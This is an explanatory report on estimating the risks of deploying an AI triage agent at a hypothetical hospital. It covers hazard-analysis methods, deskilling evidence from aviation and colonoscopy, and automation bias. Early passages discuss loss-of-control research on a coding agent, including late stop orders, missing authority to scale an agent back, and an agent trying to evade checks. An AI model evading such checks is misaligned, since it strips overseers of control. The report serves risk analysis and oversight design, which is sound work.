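Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest trial, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They applied STPA and two other methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. With STPA they found, for example, that a correct order to stop the agent can arrive too late because the alert sat in a queue or the approval took too long. With a method for analysing early plans, they found that the public documents name someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can cut it back. The hospital could easily have the same gap, where managers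 may waive a check but no one is responsible for restoring it.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They also note that a language model suggested many of the scenarios, which may have skewed the selection. Without data from a real company, they couldn't confirm that any of the problems occur.

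These trials show that STPA can produce plausible scenarios about people and organisations, which tests of a model alone would not. None of them measured whether the same people would have found fewer by brainstorming for the same number of hours. The hospital can make a rough comparison by holding the brainstorm first, putting the list away, doing the STPA, and then counting the serious scenarios it adds. Mylius recommends that AI companies run a similar pilot and record the staff time.

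However many scenarios STPA finds, it also has the advantage of linking each one to a particular instruction, hazard and loss, which a brainstormed list doesn't do. When the laboratory changes its opening hours, someone can use these links to look up which scenarios to revisit.

The analysis need not take very long. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, that judgement was made in hindsight, and one of the pilot's two authors also co-wrote the STPA handbook. A hospital with one agent and four controllers should need much less time.

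### Three other procedures

STPA works best on a description of who is supposed to control what, and is less suited to small variations in everyday work. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from these variations. Analysts describe the work as a set of functions, such as "check the agent's priority", each with up to six aspects: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, what it uses up, what regulates it and how much time it has. They connect functions wherever the output of one feeds an aspect of another, then ask what happens when several functions are at the edge of their normal range at once.

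On a given Monday, the hospital may receive many short letters from family doctors while one nurse is on leave and the agent's explanations are unusually fluent. None of these conditions is a failure, and on most days the nurses could cope with any one of them, but together they may cause the nurses to miss an urgent case.

Carlucci and colleagues found four such patterns in their coding example. In one, everyone adjusts the safeguards for sensible reasons, but the adjustments all loosen control because they respond to the same pressures. Exceptions accumulate, staff remove alarms that never caught anything, and each reviewer's workload grows. In another, the reviewer reads the agent's explanation together with its code and confirms the explanation instead of judging the code. The hospital's nurses also see the agent's explanation next to the letter, so this scenario belongs on the hospital's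 list too.

FRAM requires observing work as people actually do it. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so they modelled the work as its designers imagined it. Before launch, the hospital has a similar problem because nobody there has yet checked an agent's decisions, but it can observe how nurses sort referrals now or visit a hospital that already uses the agent. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it isn't suited to an agent that tries to evade checks.

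Causal loop diagrams are simpler. They consist of quantities joined by arrows, with a plus sign where two quantities move in the same direction and a minus sign where they move in opposite directions. If a loop has an even number of minus signs, a change in any quantity comes back round and strengthens itself. The hospital has a loop like this:

- When the share reviewed falls, nurses find fewer errors (plus).
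- When nurses find fewer errors, managers become more confident in the agent (minus).
- When managers are more confident, they reduce the share reviewed (minus).

There are two minus signs, so the loop reinforces itself. If the share reviewed falls from 1 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, nurses find 0.75 missed urgent cases a week instead of 1.5. The agent appears to have improved, but the number of missed cases that nurses don't find has risen from 0.5 to 1.25 a week. Another loop counteracts this one, because missed cases eventually lead to complaints, which lead to more checking. But a delayed cancer diagnosis may take months to be discovered, and managers could waive several more checks in that time.

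A small group can draw such a diagram in an afternoon, but almost any loop looks convincing on paper. The diagram doesn't show how strong each arrow is, who has the authority to break the loop, or what a sudden event such as a new model version would do.

The remaining procedure is to search past cases of automation and ask the same questions of each: what the machine took over, what people stopped doing, what the first sign of trouble was, and how long it took anyone to notice. Leveson and Thomas mention CAST, a companion to STPA for analysing past accidents. Cases analysed with CAST are easy to compare with the hospital's own control structure.

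Real cases can correct what a group imagines, but the record is biased towards sudden, visible harm. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) points out that incident databases contain only harms that someone observed, reported and made public. A team's gradual loss of a skill is unlikely to appear in one.

| Procedure | When it is worth the cost | What it tends to miss |
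|---|---|---|
| STPA | The safety case relies on people who check or direct the agent | Everyday variation; how likely each scenario is |
| FRAM | Analysts can watch the real work, and much depends on informal habits | Deliberate evasion; gaps in formal authority |
| Causal loop diagrams | Almost always, as a short addition to another method | Sizes, sudden events, and whether the loop exists at all |
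| Search of past cases | Similar automation has a long record elsewhere | Slow or unreported harm; effects new to AI agents |

For a single agent in one department, it seems reasonable to spend a few days searching past cases first, then do a small STPA and draw a causal loop for any scenario that gets worse over time. FRAM makes more sense at a pilot site, where there is real work to watch. Carlucci and colleagues also suggest doing STPA before FRAM, though they ran their own analyses in parallel and haven't tested the order.

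### Eight thousand imagined scenarios

La Malfa and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, using 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations, covering 209 job roles. They used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to generate scenarios of what could go wrong if an AI agent took part in each task. This produced 8,356 scenarios, each labeled with its severity and whether the agent assists a worker or replaces one.

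Capability erosion, which includes loss of skill and of the ability to oversee the agent, accounted for 1,782 scenarios, or 21.3 percent. The only larger category was errors by the agent, at 30.6 percent. In 97 percent of the capability erosion scenarios, the agent assists a worker, as it does in the hospital. Most of these scenarios, 1,420, involve people who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces.

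These are shares of imagined scenarios, so they don't mean that a fifth of workplaces will lose skills, or that assisting workers is riskier than replacing them. La Malfa and colleagues say that the shares describe only their own collection, and that the choice of tasks, prompt and model may have affected them. They prompted the model to consider how people interact with agents, and gave it a framework that lists over-reliance as a danger. They then had the same model sort the scenarios into categories. The figure of 97 percent is also partly a matter of definition, since an agent that completely replaces a worker leaves nobody on that task to lose the skill.

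The human check was small. Forty-five workers in ten roles each rated ten scenarios from their own job, so the 450 ratings covered only about 100 different scenarios. The workers found the scenarios plausible, rating them 4.03 out of 5 on average. A second language model rated the whole collection 1.80 out of 5 for originality, which suggests that many of the scenarios were familiar from existing writing about automation.

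The study is still a useful source of prompts, especially for a hospital with no safety engineer. Someone can look up the tasks of an acute care nurse and ask whether each scenario could happen locally. But past cases are still necessary. La Malfa and colleagues added 222 real workplace incidents and 11 failures from a test of several agents working together. The language model produced no scenarios in one of their fifteen categories, geopolitical and security risks, which came entirely from the incidents.

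The severity labels also need careful interpretation. About 79 percent of the capability erosion scenarios are labelled "limited", while 88 percent of the agent errors are labelled "high" or "critical", so a hospital that worked through the list from most to least severe would reach deskilling late. A nurse's loss of skill harms no one until the agent makes an error, but it then determines whether the error reaches a patient.

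### Choosing which effects to estimate

A good search produces more scenarios than anyone can make estimates for, and STPA doesn't rank them by likelihood. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank theirs because numbers drawn from public documents would have looked more reliable than they were. The hospital still needs a ranking, because it has to decide where to spend its effort.

A workable rule is to estimate an effect if a change of plausible size, alone or combined with others, could make a claim false before anyone would notice. In the hospital's case, either the catch rate or the share reviewed would have to fall by two-thirds to bring the hospital back to its baseline if the other stayed the same, and an analyst might dismiss both possibilities as far-fetched. Smaller falls are enough if both happen at once, so the hospital should estimate deskilling and drift together.

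The condition "before anyone would notice" can shorten the list of scenarios. The hospital can probably send the length of the laboratory's queue to the agent's managers every morning, and if it does, a rough estimate of the backlog is enough. The catch rate is harder to monitor, so it needs a careful estimate. An effect that nobody can estimate remains an open defeater. Scenarios that the rule excludes should stay on file with the reason, because a change to the agent or the staffing may make them relevant again.

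Someone who reviews the safety case will usually see only the finished list of scenarios. Several signs suggest that the search behind it was poor:

- **No scenario has every component working correctly.** If each one begins with an agent error or a careless nurse, the analysts looked for failures and probably missed the interactions.
- **Nothing happens after the first month.** Some scenarios should begin a year or more after launch, with different staff.
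- **All the feedback works.** A control structure with no missing, late or misleading feedback probably describes the hospital's manual more closely than its wards.
- **Management gives no unsafe instructions.** The people who commission the analysis also set the staffing and waive the checks, and analysts may be reluctant to include them.
- **The analysts rejected nothing.** Carlucci and colleagues dropped two of their FRAM patterns, one because it was unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. A list with no rejections, particularly one that a language model drafted, may never have had a critical reader.

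## Estimating how much skill people will lose

The hospital's nurses will eventually have to sort referrals without the agent, for example if the network fails, the supplier withdraws the model, or the hospital suspends the agent after a fault. How many urgent cases they miss will then depend on their unaided performance, meaning how well people do the task without the agent. Lost skill may also make nurses worse at noticing errors while the agent is running, but that needs different evidence and a separate estimate.

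The most useful measurements come from aviation and colonoscopy. Neither is much like sorting referrals, so the hospital can use these measurements to decide what range of losses to plan for, but it can't copy a number directly from them.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Pilots forget some skills much faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, had lasted surprisingly well. Their mental skills, such as remembering the next step of a procedure or picturing where the aircraft was, had deteriorated significantly. Regulations reflect this difference. Pilots who haven't flown for almost two years can still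 fly by sight without passengers, but they can't fly by instruments after more than six months away.

Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the work. To find out how this affects their skills, Casner and colleagues tested 16 working pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. All had learned to navigate without a flight management computer, which follows a stored route from one point to the next, but none still practised it.

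The pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand. During arrival at the airport, with both the autopilot and the display that shows how to steer turned off, they left their course in only 1 of 48 cases. They strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble after abandoning a landing, when a lot happens at once. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments then when flying by hand with the steering display on.

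The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the computer. Seven of the 16 misjudged when they had reached the point where a crew must abandon the landing if it can't see the runway, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*). The researchers also switched off the cockpit's fault warnings and made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but only 56 percent worked out that a heading indicator was faulty. When every airspeed reading was false, 94 percent came close to a stall.

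Casner and colleagues had no measurements of the same pilots from before they used automation, so their study can't be used to calculate how much skill the pilots had lost. Mind-wandering may be part of the cause. When the researchers asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time on autopilot, but only 7 percent of the time with the least automation. Their performance on the mental tasks was associated with how much their minds wandered while automation was on. Casner and colleagues suggest that people may keep their mental skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising the automation.

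A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), found that hand control suffers too. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach to a runway by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

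These results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in operation, such as being more than 10 knots off the assigned speed. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured pilots' average deviation, so they could detect a loss of precision too small to count as a serious error. Casner and colleagues acknowledge that hand skills showed some atrophy. Their study also had only 16 pilots, 11 of whom at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to maintain their skills. Without practice, pilots seem to become less precise at the controls but rarely fail outright. They seem to fail much more often at tasks that depend on memory and reasoning.

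Sorting referrals depends on memory and reasoning, so the results on navigation are the more worrying ones for the hospital. A nurse's twenty years of experience also offer little reassurance if none of it is recent. However, nurses who check every decision still read every letter, which gives them more practice than a pilot who never navigates without the computer. They lose some of this practice when the share reviewed, *s*, falls, as it does when a manager waives the check for one clinic.

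### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) reports that each 1 percent increase in this rate is associated with a 3 percent lower risk of developing cancer after the examination. Many clinics now use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. This AI takes over part of a task that doctors used to do by eye, though it isn't an AI agent.

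Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared those from before the clinics adopted it with those from afterwards, when the doctors were using AI for some of their other patients. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the final figures. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, with a 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 0.89. This means that the odds of finding an adenoma, the chance of finding one divided by the chance of finding none, fell by about 31 percent. (*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* gives slightly different figures from an earlier conference presentation, with a fall to 22.1 percent.)

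The fall is too large to attribute to chance, but something other than lost skill may have caused it. For example, the clinics may have become busier, or they may have tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, which would have left fewer to find in the remaining patients. Sánchez classifies the result as a "signal", a category for findings that rest on a single study or on a study design that can't rule out such explanations.

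*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant loss of skill. In this Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before they had AI and in 27.2 percent after it was taken away.

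The trial's result is still consistent with some loss of skill. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The detection rate started at 28.3 percent, which is odds of 0.283 / 0.717 = 0.395. Multiplying those odds by 0.76 gives 0.300, which is a detection rate of 0.300 / 1.300, or about 23 percent. That would be a fall of five percentage points, almost as large as the one in the Polish study. At the upper end of the interval, the rate would rise to about 31 percent. The two studies' intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a fall of roughly two to five points would fit both.

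Even that comparison is rough, because the Norwegian researchers counted polyps that weren't adenomas and left out the smallest ones. The trial would therefore not have shown a decline limited to spotting tiny polyps. Its experienced doctors also did not measurably benefit from the AI while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it. Doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to lose much skill because of it.

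The studies also differed in timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and those in the experienced group then did an average of about 170 colonoscopies each. If skill returns with practice, a poor first week would hardly affect their average results. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. For the hospital, a sudden outage would be more like the situation in Poland, while permanently withdrawing the agent would be more like the one in Norway.

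Less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9 percent of colonoscopies before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. But the first and last phases were on average about seventeen months apart, and doctors early in their careers would normally improve over that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI didn't decline.

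The hospital would be wrong to assume from this evidence either that nurses will keep all their skill or that the Polish figure applies everywhere. The average could also hide large differences between people. Three of the six experienced Norwegian doctors found fewer polyps after AI was introduced and three found more, although some of that difference is surely luck.

### People who learn the task with AI

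An experienced nurse can lose a skill, but a new nurse who starts with the agent may never learn it. Evidence on newcomers is better in one respect, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 17 percent lower. They also weren't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

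The researchers watched the screen recordings and identified six ways developers used the assistant. Average quiz scores ranged from 24 to 39 percent for three of them, which included handing over the whole task, and from 65 to 86 percent for the other three, in which developers asked for explanations or made sure they understood the code it gave them. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who learned more may have done so because they were more motivated.

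In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with a coding agent that edited their code directly or with a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. Students with the agent finished faster and made games that worked better, but understood their own code much less well. Among the agent's users, novices' code was as accurate as that of more skilled students, but the novices scored lower on comprehension.

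This last finding means that a hospital can't tell a skilled nurse from an unskilled one by looking only at work done with the agent, so it has to test nurses without the agent.

Other experiments have found both losses and gains in skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) collects many of them. In Bastani and colleagues' trial with about a thousand high-school students, an AI tutor raised scores on maths practice by 48 percent, but students later scored 17 percent lower than the control group on an exam without it. When the same model gave hints instead of solutions, practice scores rose by 127 percent and the researchers detected no deficit on the exam. Barcaui found that students who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But in Contractor and Reyes's study of 211 people, access to an AI assistant improved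 unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts.

Fan concludes that the effect of AI on people's unaided ability ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive, varying with either the kind of help they receive or how much of the thinking they do themselves. Fan also warns that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population, because the experiments are too small and specific and the large datasets on AI use don't include tests of what people can do alone.

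Most of these experiments lasted from under an hour to a few weeks and involved students or programmers, so they provide little evidence about how skilled a hospital nurse will be in their second year. They do make it plausible that new nurses at two hospitals with the same agent could end up with very different levels of skill, depending on whether they have to form their own view of a referral.

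Surveys give a rough idea of which skills people lose first. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 percent of software practitioners named skill degradation as a challenge. This is only a reported concern, and people are poor judges of their own skill. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) is more specific. Programmers reported that with AI they spent less time reading documentation, stepping through code and talking problems through with colleagues, but solved hard problems on their own about as much as before. The hospital could ask its nurses a similar question, since a nurse who no longer discusses unusual referrals with a colleague has lost some practice even if test results haven't changed yet.

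### Juniors whom nobody hires

An institution can also lose skill without anyone getting worse at the job. Suppose the invented hospital has ten nurses who sort referrals, and after two years six are original nurses and four are new. If the original nurses would now miss 4 percent of urgent cases on their own and the new ones 9 percent, the team would miss 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6 percent. Once all the original nurses have left, the figure would be 9 percent, even if they had taken refresher courses.

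Skill loss gets worse if the hospital stops hiring junior staff because the agent does the work they used to start on. Harker (2026) argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* that the routine work in these jobs also trained people for harder work, almost as a by-product. When an agent does the routine work more cheaply, the employer has to pay for the training separately or go without it. Each employer also has a reason to leave the training to others and hire experienced people later, but that can't work if they all do it.

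The American labour market shows signs of this, but the cause is uncertain. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to study occupations where AI can do much of the work. In those occupations, employment fell by 16 percent in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25, but stayed stable among experienced workers. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it.

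*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would suggest, mostly because employers never made the hires (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the broader economy.

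AI may not fully explain the gap, according to the report, because interest rates rose and companies had hired unusually many people during the pandemic. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covers another report's conclusion that AI isn't the main or only cause of unemployment among graduates.

To estimate how many nurses it will be short of, a hospital needs its own staff records rather than any of these figures. It can count how many of its nurses have ever sorted referrals without the agent, and work out from normal turnover when that number will be too small to cover an outage. With ten nurses, this takes a few minutes.

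### What lost skill costs in an outage

The invented hospital misses 0.5 urgent cases in a normal week with the agent. Suppose the agent is unavailable for four weeks a year and nurses sort the referrals alone. If they are as good as they were before launch, they miss 1.5 a week, and the yearly total is 48 × 0.5 + 4 × 1.5 = 30. If their unaided miss rate has doubled to 6 percent, they miss 3 a week, and the total is 48 × 0.5 + 4 × 3 = 36. The baseline, with nurses sorting alone all year at their pre-launch skill, is 52 × 1.5 = 78.

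Lost skill therefore accounts for six missed cases a year, and the hospital still does much better than before. But the doubling was only an assumption. If the hospital replaces it with the Polish result, the answer depends heavily on how it does so.

In Poland the detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. If nurses who recognise 97 percent of urgent cases also got worse by a fifth, they would recognise about 76 percent and miss 24 percent. The hospital could instead apply the odds ratio of 0.69. The odds that a nurse recognises an urgent case would then fall from 97 to 3, or about 32, to about 22, which means missing 4.3 percent of urgent cases. The Polish study does not show which calculation suits referrals. The lower figure is perhaps more plausible, because nurses who start at 97 percent must find most urgent cases easy to recognise.

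| Nurses' unaided miss rate | Reason for considering it | Missed in a week without the agent | Missed in a year with four such weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Skill as it was before launch | 1.5 | 30 |
| 4.3% | Polish odds ratio | 2.1 | 33 |
| 6% | Doubling, as assumed | 3 | 36 |
| 9% | Only newcomers left | 4.5 | 42 |
| 24% | Polish relative fall | 12 | 72 |
| 27% | Break-even with the baseline | 13.5 | 78 |

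Even the most pessimistic of these estimates is just below the baseline. So if nurses keep checking the agent effectively the rest of the time, four weeks of outages are unlikely to falsify the claim that patients are at least as safe as before.

At a miss rate of 6 percent, the hospital would exceed the baseline after about 21 weeks without the agent in one year. An ordinary network fault won't last that long, but a supplier's withdrawal of the model might. Nurses would presumably regain some skill during such a long outage, as the Norwegian doctors may have done.

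A yearly total also makes outages look milder than they are, because it combines them with the weeks when the agent was working. During an outage, the service misses twice as many urgent cases as the old service did. The safety case should therefore state the figure for a week without the agent separately. The table also leaves out speed. Nurses who are out of practice may get through 700 referrals a week instead of 1,000, leaving the rest to wait. Such a backlog is more likely if the hospital has cut the number of nurses because it needed fewer of them with the agent.

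These calculations are a poor substitute for measuring the nurses' skill directly. The hospital can take old referrals whose outcome it knows and ask each nurse to sort them without the agent's answer. It should run this test before launch and repeat it at intervals, with different referrals each time. The smaller the change it wants to detect, the more referrals it needs.

### Ways to keep the skill

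The most direct remedy is to have nurses do some of the work without the agent, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. The studies of pilots are consistent with this. Most of Casner's pilots sometimes flew by hand and could still do it, but none practised old-fashioned navigation, and most made serious mistakes at it. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent practice was the better predictor. But the researchers in both studies did not control how much pilots practised, so the results may arise because conscientious pilots both practise more and fly better.

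Nurses miss more urgent cases alone than with the agent, so unaided practice causes some extra missed cases. Suppose the hospital's nurses sort 5 percent of referrals alone in each of the 48 normal weeks. At their original skill, they would miss 48 × 0.05 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 2.4 more cases a year. If the practice stops their miss rate from doubling, it prevents 6 missed cases during the four weeks of outages, so it is worth doing. With only one week of outages a year, it would prevent 1.5 missed cases and cause about 2.6. If outages were its only concern, a hospital with a very reliable agent could therefore do more harm through practice than through lost skill.

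The hospital can prevent most of this loss of skill by having nurses record their own decision before seeing the agent's answer. The nurses get practice, and the agent can still catch what they miss. The main drawback is the time it takes, since the nurse has to read the letter from scratch and someone has to settle any disagreements between the nurse and the agent.

Practice on old or invented referrals puts no patient at risk. One hour a month for ten nurses comes to 120 hours a year, and the same sessions can serve as the test of unaided performance. But the evidence that simulation works is weaker than one might expect. Pilots in Casner's study who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others when instruments failed. One explanation the researchers offer is that such training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't teach a general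 method. The hospital should therefore keep changing the cases and include some without warning the nurses.

Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest rotation for long-haul pilots, who could switch more often to short-haul flights, where they land more frequently. They inferred this remedy from differences between groups of pilots and didn't test it. The hospital could similarly keep one clinic where nurses sort referrals by hand, and send every nurse there for a few weeks a year. If the clinic received a twentieth of the urgent cases, the hospital would miss about as many as if nurses sorted 5 percent of referrals without the agent. The rota would be harder to organise, but the hospital would always have a few nurses in full practice to call on when the agent fails.

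Newcomers have no skill to maintain yet, so they need something else. The experiments on learning suggest that they should form their own judgement before they see the agent's, and should get hints and explanations rather than answers. They also need to hear whether they were right. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which students who received only prompts to reflect on their work often didn't act on them, while direct feedback roughly tripled the odds that a student would revise. In another trial by Kumar and colleagues, people improved substantially at empathic communication when they practised it while an AI evaluated and guided them. An agent could evaluate and guide a new nurse's work on practice referrals in the same way, although nobody in these trials was learning to sort referrals.

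The invented hospital could sensibly start by having new nurses sort several hundred old referrals, with feedback, before they use the agent. All nurses could then decide on one referral in twenty before seeing the agent's decision, and take a short unaided test every quarter. This takes some staff time and causes almost no extra missed cases. If the test shows that the miss rate is rising anyway, the hospital can add a rotation.

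The safety case should cite the nurses' measured miss rate without the agent, the date of the test, and the number of nurses who took it. Managers will be tempted to cite training hours instead because they are easy to count. But hours alone don't show that people have kept a skill, since Casner's pilots had plenty of them.

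## Estimating how many of the agent's errors reviewers will catch

The nurses' unaided skill matters in the few weeks a year when the agent is down, but the rest of the time patients depend on how many of the agent's errors the nurses catch. Suppose the agent at the hypothetical hospital misses 2 urgent cases a week, and the nurses' catch rate falls from 0.75 at launch to 0.40. Urgent cases that both miss then rise from 0.5 a week to 2 × (1 − 0.40) = 1.2 a week, even though the agent has not changed and nurses still check every decision.

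Over 48 normal weeks, that comes to about 34 extra missed cases. By comparison, doubling the nurses' unaided miss rate would add 6 a year if outages last four weeks. In normal weeks, the hospital would still miss slightly fewer cases than its baseline of 1.5 a week. If managers also cut the share reviewed to 0.6, it would miss 1.52 a week, slightly more than before it had an agent.

### Automation bias and complacency

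Automation bias here means accepting a machine's wrong suggestion when the evidence against it is available, as when a nurse reads about a patient's sudden weight loss and still accepts the suggestion "routine". Complacency means checking a machine less closely because it is usually right, as when a nurse skims the letter and misses the weight loss. In a 2010 review summarised by *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey explained both as problems of how people divide their attention. The hospital can't tell the two apart from its records, because the log shows an approval either way.

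Both are likely to get worse when errors are rare. The agent misses 2 urgent cases in 1,000 decisions, so each of the hospital's ten nurses comes across such an error about once every five weeks, and a nurse who overlooks one may never find out. Rarity also changes what nurses expect. One in 20 referrals was urgent when they sorted them all themselves, but only about one in 475 of those the agent marks routine is urgent. A nurse who finds an ambiguous letter among these therefore has good reason to think it is routine, and will nearly always be right.

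Reviewers who handle many decisions have less time for each one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check. Time pressure may also make the resulting errors more serious. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated a percentage from tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. They gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. Time pressure didn't change how often they did this, but it made their final estimates less accurate.

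### Computer aids for reading mammograms

Breast screening has one of the longest records of people working with a fallible machine. Computer aids mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. In a British trial, 50 readers examined 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, both with and without the aid. The aid had no significant effect on the average share of cancer cases they recalled.

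*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what happens when the aid is wrong. The study used 60 mammograms with 30 cancers, 20 of which the aid had failed to mark correctly. Twenty readers who used the aid recalled 52 percent of the cancer cases for further tests, while 19 other readers who worked without it recalled 68 percent. Where the aid had put no mark at all on a cancer, the figures were 21 percent with the aid and 46 percent without it.

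Even excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on film, readers still recalled only 33 percent of the unmarked cancers with the aid, compared with 54 percent without it. The researchers couldn't assign readers at random, because they added the unaided group only after the first result surprised them. The readers who used the aid had also learned in the earlier trial that it was fairly reliable. Of the ten who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, although it had missed about twice as many.

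Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have stopped searching an unmarked film too soon, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the missing mark as reassurance. A hospital can reduce complacency with shorter sessions or a lighter workload, but a well-rested nurse may still take the agent's "routine" label as reassurance.

Patient Care, a medical newsletter, describes a separate study with a similar pattern. Doctors found about 83 percent of the visible cancerous masses that the aid marked, whether or not they used it. Of those it left unmarked, they found 37.4 percent without the aid and 30.1 percent with it.

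The City team then reanalysed the original trial and found that its average had concealed effects in both directions. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) rated each reader by how well they told cancers from healthy cases without the aid. With the aid, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six best readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 hardest.

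The loss among the best readers is the less certain finding, because it comes from about 90 decisions and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. They also chose the six readers by their unaided scores in the same trial, and some of those scores were probably lucky. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that luck doesn't explain the result.

Wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists less than inexperienced ones in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. The hospital can expect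 its experienced reviewers to catch more errors than its newcomers, but the agent's errors may mislead them too.

In ordinary practice, the average effect of these aids seems small. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* cites a study of 323,973 women in which radiologists found 85.3 percent of cancers with an aid and 87.3 percent without. A hospital can use that average to decide whether to buy an aid, but can learn little from it about the catch rate, which depends only on the cases the aid gets wrong.

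### Wrong advice from language models

Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training in using AI. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

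If the whole difference arose in the three altered cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below what they achieved without AI.

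The study most like the hospital's arrangement is Biro and colleagues' from 2025, in which primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. The doctors missed two-thirds of the drafts with errors on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Their catch rate of about one-third is lower than the 0.40 in the hospital's pessimistic case.

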